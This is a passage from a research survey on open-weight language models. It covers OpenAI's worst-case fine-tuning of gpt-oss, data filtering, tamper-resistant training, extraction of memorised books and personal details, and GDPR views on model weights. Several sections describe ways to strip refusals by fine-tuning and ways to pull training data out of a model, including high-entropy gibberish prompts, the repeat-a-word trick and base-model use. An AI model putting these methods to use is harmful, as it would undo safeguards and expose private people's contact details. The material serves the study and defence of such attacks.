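Permanence also has advantages. As Zingg and colleagues note, nobody can take a downloaded model away from users who have the computers to run it. A hospital that builds a system on Llama 2 does not have to worry that Meta will withdraw the model or change how it behaves. If Meta could recall copies from criminals, it could also recall the hospital's copy.

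### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot take back weights once they are released, so it has to look for serious problems beforehand. Developers usually did this by checking how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could.

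They imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They first trained a version to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

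The researchers compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, the company's warning level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
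|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Higher than all three |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
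| Professional hacking contests | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped most in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It made little difference in hacking, because the original model had not refused any of those tasks and failed mostly through mistakes such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

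OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, without advancing the frontier much. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

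This was a much harder test than Meta's test of Llama 2, but it has limits. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But a real attacker might have better training data or tools and get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. The weights will also still be available when people invent better ways to fine-tune them. Wallace and colleagues add that comparing each new model with existing ones is not enough, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looks alarming.

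A worst-case test also depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang found that developers often leave this vague, and proposed that they specify six things in advance: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make companies' tests easier to compare, but few such tests exist. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

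### Filtering the pretraining data

Testing can lead a developer not to release a model, but it does not make the model safer. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. An attacker would then have to teach the model that knowledge, which should be harder than removing its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to know little about a set of biology topics that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on those topics. A program then flagged training documents containing at least two of the terms. The strongest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the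 documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

They measured the result with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to game. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a second test in which the model did not see the choices side by side.

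The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous topics and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights), using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by later training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the leading alternative defences.

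The researchers' longest attacks, at ten thousand steps, took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting good training material would be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much this would slow down a real attacker.

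Filtering is also easy to get around, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it handles dangerous material, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

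The researchers also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics to the training text. This did not work and often raised the models' scores on the tests. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the right answers.

### When filtering works

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction, possibly because half of a source is still plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document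 their strongest filter flagged. Because gpt-oss and o4-mini also differed in other ways, the comparison is inconclusive.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts may appear in a small share of its training text. But a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training.

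Their explanation gives some support to Meta's decision not to filter Llama 2's pretraining text aggressively for toxicity. Meta wanted the base models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and worried that a filter might remove too much text about some groups of people. Touvron and colleagues also observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. But these arguments concern toxicity, and would not justify leaving in detailed knowledge about weapons, if the training text contained any.

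Filters can also remove information that honest users need. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, including some that a biologist might have found useful. The problem is harder in cybersecurity, because attacking and defending a computer system require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge in this field.

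### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attack on the model, checks what harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would restore less of it. Repeating this should make harmful behaviour hard to recover.

Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams test the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Developers may test a defence against only a few attacks, while an attacker can keep changing methods until one works.

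Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests to make such claims easier to check. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and tried many settings for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept most of its general ability, since an attacker has little use for a model that answers everything with nonsense. Every model failed against at least one attack. One defence reduced the damage somewhat, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to about 18%.

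Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and got similar results. Some of these defences helped against a much weaker attack, so they might still be useful against accidental damage. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on a 32B and a 70B model, without added defences, showed no sign that larger models resist better. The study covered only defences that try to preserve refusals, so its results are not evidence against data filtering.

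Of the two ways to protect the weights, filtering currently has better evidence. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update described protections for open-weight models as immature overall, and Casper and colleagues still found large gaps in 2026. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them too burdensome for most attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public, and calls for better tools to trace harmful models to their origins.

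Developers can also delay publishing the weights, which they cannot undo. In a staged release, a company first offers the model as a closed service or to a small group, watches how people use it, and fixes what it can. Meta may have done something like this in 2026, if Lambert is right that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The closed stage can reveal problems in ordinary use, but the company will not learn how people would alter the weights until it publishes them.

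## Recovering training data and personal information from the weights

Meta did not publish Llama 2's training text, but the weights contain pieces of it, and people can get the model to reproduce some of them. Researchers have recovered many long passages from Llama 2. They know much less about how often the model outputs private details, and they disagree about which outputs count as leaks.

### Memorisation, extraction and inference

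Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower, and means getting the model to write the passage out. They add that extracting a long passage is good evidence of memorisation, because the text could only have come from the weights.

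Maria Lopes is an invented piano teacher. Suppose a page in the training text reads "To book a lesson, call Maria Lopes on", followed by her phone number. Someone with the model could try to learn about her in several ways.

| Method | What the person starts with | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction with a known prefix | The words just before the number | The number |
| Extraction without a known prefix | Nothing from the page | Any memorised text that comes out, which could include the number |
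| Membership inference | The whole page | Whether the page was in the training text |
| Attribute inference | Other things Lopes has written | Something she never stated, such as her age |

Extraction with a known prefix mainly measures memorisation. Someone who has the exact words before Lopes's number usually has the number too, unless the page has since disappeared or their copy is censored. Extraction without a known prefix is closer to what a stranger could do. An attacker may also know only a person's name and ask the model for their address. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such prompts recovered fewer personal details than prompts copied from the training text.

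Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, and membership inference uses this to test whether a document was in the training set. The attacker already has the document, but its presence in the training set can be secret. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on the records of its HIV patients, proof that a person's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

Attribute inference does not depend on memorisation. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post that mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. A model can infer that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 30, though the post states neither. The model uses the post and general knowledge, so deleting every mention of the writer from the training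 text would not prevent the inference. In a test on 525 synthetic conversations, Makhlouf and colleagues found that Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models inferred attributes better than Llama 2.

### Why repetition leads to memorisation

Each time a passage comes up in training, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make each next token in the passage more probable. Adjustments for other text can largely cancel out a single adjustment, but a passage that appears a hundred times shifts the weights in the same direction a hundred times.

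Makhlouf and colleagues measured the effect on real contact details. They used seven models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes publicly available emails from the American energy company Enron. They identified 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in these emails and counted how often each occurred. They then sent the models 315,000 prompts and searched the answers for those addresses and numbers.

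| Times an email address occurs in the training data | Addresses recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% |

The share of phone numbers recovered rose similarly, from 1.4% of those that occurred once to 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. Contact details often repeat because people put them in email signatures, which are included in every message and quoted in replies.

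The number of real addresses a model produces also depends on its size. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the 160M model produced an average of 6 per 5,000 prompts and the 1.4B model produced 263 when the prompt was a blank email header. The largest Llama 2 model is 50 times the size of the 1.4B Pythia model, but Meta trained it on different text.

Meta also repeated text from the most factual sources in Llama 2's training data, which Touvron and colleagues report was meant to improve the model's knowledge and reduce made-up answers. The repetition probably made the model memorise more of those sources, which are more likely to be reference works than private pages.

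### Calculating the chance of extraction

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage on one try and something else on the next. The useful question is how often the passage comes out. For a prefix followed by a passage of 50 tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$, the chance of getting the whole passage word for word is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

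This product is tiny for ordinary text. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a $p$ of 0.1% or more as evidence that the model has memorised the passage. Some passages have a much higher $p$. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a model from the first Llama family had a $p$ of about 35%, so generating it would take about three tries on average.

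The chance of extracting the passage at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A hundred tries would give about 10%, and 5,000 tries would give more than 99%. Someone who can see only a model's answers would therefore fail on all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time, and could wrongly conclude that the passage is not in the weights.

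Someone with the weights can calculate $p$ without sampling. They run the prefix and the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it gives to the passage's tokens. An author can check a book this way, as Lopes can her own number. A snooper who knows all but the last four digits of a number could also calculate $p$ for each of the 10,000 possible endings and find the most probable one.

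A low $p$ can be misleading because it covers only exact copies. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which passages with a $p$ of around 0.1% often came out almost word for word on the first try when the model always chose the most probable token.

### Books in Llama 3.1

Cooper and colleagues calculated $p$ throughout 200 books from Books3, using 14 open-weight models. They took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first half as the prefix and the second half as the passage, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 overlapping stretches. They tested only base models, since chat models tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

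Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. When given only the first few words of the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, the model could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Such differences between books explain why this result is consistent with the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta's expert never got more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama. People quote and copy Harry Potter all over the web, so the model probably saw many of its passages repeatedly, far more often than it would see a private phone number that appears on one page.

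### Extracting text from Llama 2 without a known prefix

In 2023, Nasr and others found that they could sometimes make a model output training text by telling it to repeat a word forever. After a while, the model would stop repeating and write something else, which was occasionally a memorised passage. They also prompted models with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and reports trying them on Llama 2.

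The repetition trick turned out to be unreliable. Llama 2 70B stopped repeating in 78% of 500 attempts, but it usually went on to write something meaningless. Ko and colleagues noticed that when memorised text did appear, the model had first been very uncertain about its next token for a sustained stretch. They measured the uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{u} p_u \log p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the probability of each possible next token $u$. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

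They then wrote a program to search for prompts that keep the entropy high. It starts with a short string of tokens, uses the weights to find replacements likely to raise the average entropy, keeps the best one and repeats this up to 200 times. The finished prompts look like gibberish. For chat models, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on questions paired with answers to other questions, to weaken its tendency to give sensible replies.

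The researchers generated 500 outputs with each method and counted those that contained at least 50 tokens in a row from open training datasets, leaving out highly repetitive text.

| Method | Llama 2 70B base model | Llama 2 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fragments of Wikipedia | 8.6% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| High-entropy prompts | 22.2% | 1.2% |
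| High-entropy prompts after mismatched fine-tuning | Not reported | 3.0% |

The 22.2% is the share of outputs that contained a match (111 of 500), not the share of its training text that Llama 2 has memorised or the share of its outputs that contain personal information. The matches Ko and colleagues examined were often factual summaries, software metadata and formal or institutional text.

The researchers also had to search open datasets because Meta had not published its own. A 50-token match means the model very likely saw the passage during training, but not necessarily in the document they found. They would have missed any memorised text that was only in Meta's collection, so the true rate of memorisation could be higher.

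The chat model gave up much less, even after the extra fine-tuning. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by using the base model.

### Personal details in Llama's training text

Touvron and colleagues report that Llama 2's pretraining text excludes certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information. They say Meta also put each dataset through its standard privacy and legal review but did no other filtering. Phone numbers and home addresses on the remaining sites therefore presumably stayed in.

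Tests of later Llama models give some idea of what personal information could be recovered. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave each model the 200 tokens preceding a personal detail in the web-page part of the Pile and checked whether it produced the detail exactly. Llama 3.2 3B did so for 329 of 4,695 email addresses (7%), 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (13%) and 548 of 9,005 Twitter handles (6%).

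Meta has not confirmed that it trained Llama 3.2 on these pages, but Nazare and colleagues take the results as a sign that it used at least some of them. The attacker also needs nearly the exact wording. When the researchers reworded the prompts in English, the models they tested produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. Translating the prompts faithfully had less effect on the Llama model, which still produced 192 of the email addresses when prompted in Italian.

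### Which outputs count as leaks

Models readily produce contact details that do not exist. In one test, Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B 5,000 prompts that invited it to write contact details, such as half-finished sentences about sending an email. On average, the answers contained 1,632 different email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the Enron part of the training data. For phone numbers, the figures were 939 and 15. Some of the others may have come from elsewhere in the Pile, which the researchers did not check. Still, counting every plausible address as a leak would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

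Even a real address may not be private. Sivashanmugam (2025), in *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3*, gave Llama 3.2 1B the prompt "account number:" and got the name of Suncorp Bank and a PO box. Sivashanmugam found the same details through Google and counted them as personal information extracted from the training data. The match does suggest that the address was in the training data, but banks publish their postal addresses.

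A private person's number is different, even if it was once on a public page. Lopes might have put her number online for pupils and taken it down when she stopped teaching. A search engine would eventually drop the page, but a model that had memorised the number could still give it out.

Correct guesses are harder to classify. If a prompt contains someone's name and employer, a model may produce the right email address just by putting the two together in the usual way. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that researchers have often mistaken such guesses for memorisation. They measure how much of the answer the prompt already gives away:

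$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail}}{\text{length of the detail}}$$

If a ten-digit phone number follows a fax number with the same first nine digits, $c$ is 0.9. The researchers adapt the formula somewhat for email addresses and phone numbers.

They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens before a personal detail in its training text. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 email addresses (1.08% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). On average, $c$ was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Among prompts with $c$ below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two.

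Luo and colleagues conclude that guessing from cues explains the reported leaks better than memorisation does. They are right that completing an address from a name is weak evidence of memorisation, and an attacker could often make the same guess without a model. Makhlouf and colleagues still count correct guesses as leaks, because the output contains a real person's contact details.

Cues in the prompt cannot explain all of Makhlouf and colleagues' results, though. Their blank email header contained no names or digits, yet GPT-J 6B produced an average of 374 real addresses and 76 real phone numbers per 5,000 prompts. Some may have been correct by chance, since a company's email addresses follow a pattern and its phone numbers often share their first digits. But repetition in the training data mattered much more than we would expect if most of the matches were due to chance.

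The choice of training text may account for much of the disagreement, since email archives are full of repeated signatures. Luo and colleagues used models trained on web pages and also found very few real details when they asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without any cue. Llama 2's training text came mostly from the web, so their result is probably the better guide to it, although their models were much smaller than Llama 2 70B.

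### Open and closed models compared

Keeping the weights secret does not prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books almost word for word from Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They include *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, the same two that Cooper and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

Having the weights makes little difference to membership inference. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks on open-weight models are only slightly stronger than attacks on closed ones, and that both are generally weak against models trained on large general collections of text. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages, and did little better than guessing. A blogger who wants to know whether Meta trained Llama 2 on a particular post is therefore unlikely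 to find out from the weights.

Someone who downloads a model can extract training data more easily than a customer of a closed model. A company that runs a closed model can limit how many prompts a customer sends and block answers that contain phone numbers or long copied passages. Someone running Llama 2 at home can make a million attempts and pay only for the computing. They can also calculate $p$ directly and use the weights to search for better prompts, as Ko and colleagues did.

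New extraction methods will also work on old copies of Llama 2, which Meta cannot update. But neither people who download the model nor customers of a closed service have the training text to check outputs against, so both may struggle to tell memorized text from made-up text.

### Models fine-tuned on private records

The risk is higher when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the dataset is usually small and training often repeats each record several times.

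In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 news items for up to ten passes. They then tested whether a membership inference attack could tell these items from 1,000 others. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training item above a random outside one, so guessing gives 50%. The attack scored 97.8% when they fine-tuned all the weights. It scored over 80% with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains a small set of added weights, and about 60% with two other lightweight methods, prefix-tuning and P-tuning.

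In another experiment, the researchers planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in a set of Wikipedia articles. The roughly 90 copies made up 0.25% of the training samples. After full fine-tuning or LoRA, the model completed the code when given the start of the sentence. Because the researchers used public text and an invented secret repeated many times, these figures do not predict how much a model would reveal about real patients.

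Open weights make it easier to attack fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues describe an earlier attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. If a clinic fine-tunes Llama 2 and the new weights leak, anyone can download Meta's original and look for records that the clinic's version predicts unusually well compared with the original. The clinic therefore has good reason to guard the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the records.

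### Defences and their costs

**Deduplication** means removing repeated text before training. The Enron results suggest that it could help a lot, because the 20% of email addresses that occurred at least 14 times accounted for 83% of those recovered. If all 86,689 addresses had leaked at the same rate as those that occurred only once, the researchers would have recovered about 150 instead of 1,843. This estimate is rough because that rate is based on only three recovered addresses.

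Deduplication takes little compute compared with training, but removing only identical documents leaves repeated passages, such as the same signature at the bottom of a hundred different emails. A developer can remove these shorter passages too, but may also cut text that is worth repeating. Deduplication also conflicts with Meta's decision to show Llama 2 its most factual sources more often.

**Scrubbing** means finding personal details in the training text and deleting or masking them. Software can easily spot most email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but it has more trouble recognizing a sentence that reveals someone's illness. It can also delete useful information, such as the number of a public helpline, unless the developer makes exceptions. Nazare and colleagues note that such methods have scaled poorly to large, messy collections of text. Removing whole sites, as Meta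 did, is simpler, but it leaves personal details on every other site untouched.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. At each step, the software caps the size of each example's adjustment to the weights and then adds random noise to the total. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one example, and $M$ is the training process. For any set $S$ of possible finished models, the method guarantees that

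$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and a stronger guarantee. If an attacker has to guess whether a record was in the training set, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the guarantee limits their success rate to about

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This is 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 but 99.995% when $\varepsilon$ is 10, which is hardly a limit at all.

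In practice, Du and colleagues got much better protection than the larger values of $\varepsilon$ guarantee. Differential privacy lowered the attack's AUC to about 58% for every fine-tuning method, and reducing $\varepsilon$ further made little difference. It also made the planted code much harder to extract, even with $\varepsilon$ at 50. But these results show only what today's attacks can do.

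The noise also made the models worse at predicting text. The decline was fairly small with full fine-tuning and LoRA but severe with prefix-tuning. Full fine-tuning gave the best balance of privacy and quality, but it needs the most computation. The guarantee covers one example at a time, so it is much weaker for a phone number that appears in 50 records. Using the method for pretraining would be a far bigger undertaking, and Nazare and colleagues describe differentially private training in general as costly and harmful to a model's usefulness.

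A developer can also try to remove personal details after training. Ruzzetti and colleagues first use extraction attacks to find details the model has memorised. They then calculate changes to the weights that make it output a placeholder such as "mail@domain.com" instead. On GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, this greatly reduced the number of leaks, in some cases to zero, without noticeably harming the models' general abilities.

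The method requires the training text, because the editor must know which passages to look for. Meta could use it before releasing a new model, but someone who downloads Llama 2 could apply it only to details they had already discovered. An edit may also leave the same information retrievable in other ways. Nazare and colleagues cite research on unlearning, a related way of removing knowledge, in which facts deleted in English usually remained in Spanish or Chinese.

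## Whether a weight file contains personal data, and what the law can then require

European law gives people rights over personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether those rights cover a file of model weights. Suppose Llama 2 memorised the phone number of Maria Lopes, the invented piano teacher. If the weights contain personal data in the legal sense, she may have a claim against Meta and against every European company that keeps a copy. If they don't, she can complain about how Meta trained the model and about answers that give out her number, but not about the file.

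### Personal data, controllers and erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a person who has been or could be identified. Lopes's number counts even without her name beside it, if someone could find out whose it is. Information is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, if nobody could link it to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time needed and the technology available.

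France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains in *AI system development* that a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Storing the data is enough to count as processing. A controller needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent. Another ground is legitimate interest, which covers processing that a controller needs for a lawful purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it.

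People can ask a controller to erase their data in certain situations, such as when the controller processed it unlawfully, or when they object and the controller has no compelling reason to continue. The GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, so it probably does not apply to a hobbyist who runs Llama 2 at home.

### The Hamburg commissioner's argument

In July 2024, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg argued that language models store no personal data. The reasoning in the commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) has four steps:

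1. Before training, software cuts text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments identifies anyone.
2. Training turns the text into numbers that represent how fragments relate to one another. The model captures general patterns and loses the references to particular people.
3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated codes such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. Tokens and weights do not.
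4. The weights therefore contain no personal data, and storing them is not processing.

Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. A model can produce a real detail by coincidence. The Court disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The commissioner argued that extraction takes skill and time, and that checking the results requires the original training text. Bypassing a developer's protections might also be illegal in Germany.

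The second step describes most of Llama 2's training text fairly well, but not the passages the model memorised. A model that can recite a book from its opening words has kept more than general patterns. No single weight contains Lopes's number, but the weights together may produce it when someone runs the model.

The arguments about effort are also weaker for a downloaded model, since nobody limits an attacker's attempts or filters the answers. An attacker would need the training text to prove that a number came from that text, but could find out whether the number is Lopes's by ringing it. The commissioner's main argument does not depend on effort, though, because if the third step is right, the weights are not personal data however easy extraction becomes.

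### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, to settle the matter in September 2024. The Board's answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), starts from different premises:

1. Information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.
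2. Personal data from the training text can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and people can sometimes get it out.
3. An authority has to consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model.
4. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous only if the chance of obtaining anyone's data from it is insignificant, whether people examine the weights or send prompts.

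The developer must show this with documents and tests, and the authority judges each model separately. Evidence that a model resists one kind of attack does not show that it resists others.

The Hamburg commissioner considers how a model stores information, while the EDPB considers what people can extract from it. The EDPB's approach fits the extraction research better, but it is hard to apply. The chance of extracting personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training text, and the Board gives no figure for "insignificant". In the Enron experiment, models output 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred only once. An authority could reasonably call that a small risk on average, although the risk was not small for those three people.

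The two positions have different consequences for a model that anyone can download.

| Question | Hamburg commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Is keeping a copy of the weights processing? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Does public release matter? | The paper does not discuss it separately | Yes, because unknown people may attack the model in unknown ways |
| Can people demand changes to the weights? | No, their rights cover only inputs and outputs | Yes, in principle, if the model is not anonymous |
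| Does unlawful training affect a company that later uses the model? | No | Possibly, if the model is not anonymous |

Llama 2 would probably fail the EDPB's test, because Meta cannot rely on filters to keep people from extracting data. The CNIL also says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data that people can extract, especially about public figures.

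The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the outputs. For a public download, this leads to much the same result as the EDPB's test, since anyone can prompt the model and see its outputs.

Authorities across the EU are supposed to take the utmost account of the Board's opinion, so it carries more weight than a discussion paper from one German state. But the opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which had not ruled on language models when the Hamburg commissioner wrote that paper.

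### French guidance on open models

In *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), the CNIL treats publishing the weights as the minimum for calling a model open source. It says the benefits of openness should count in favour of a developer relying on legitimate interest, provided the developer also takes steps to limit harm. It does not always recommend publishing the training data, because doing so can put the people in it at risk. By withholding Llama 2's training text, Meta made the model harder to check but also avoided publishing any personal data the text contained, such as phone numbers.

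*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), another CNIL guide, explains how developers can determine whether a model is anonymous. In one example, an organisation trains a language model on huge public datasets without removing personal details. The CNIL concludes that the organisation must test the model with extraction attacks. Licence terms that restrict access or use can supplement technical protection but cannot replace it.

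If a model is not anonymous, everyone who distributes or uses it has duties under the GDPR, according to the CNIL. They must have a legal ground, inform people, respect their rights and keep the model secure. It is less clear how developers and users should divide these duties. The CNIL had planned to issue recommendations on this, including for open source, in the second half of 2025. It was still promising them in January 2026, and Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists the GDPR's application to non-anonymous models among the CNIL's tasks for that year.

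### Erasing a phone number

Suppose Lopes asks Meta to erase her number after people have made thousands of copies of Llama 2. Meta is responsible for the original training and the release, because it chose the text and decided to publish the weights. A company that runs its own copy is responsible for what it does with that copy.

In the Hamburg commissioner's view, Lopes has no claim over the weights, but she can ask Meta to delete her number from any training text it still has. She can also ask a company that runs a Llama 2 chatbot to stop it from giving out the number.

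On the EDPB's view, she probably does, but first someone has to establish that the number is in the weights. The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person, and suggests that they ask the person for prompts that make the model produce it. Lopes could send Meta the sentence that came before her number on her old web page. Because the weights are public, she could also get someone to run the test without Meta's help, which she could not do with a closed model.

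Meta would normally have a month to respond, or three if the request is complex. It could then weigh the harm to Lopes against the cost of a remedy. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that gives accurate information about their official role. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must offer a solution.

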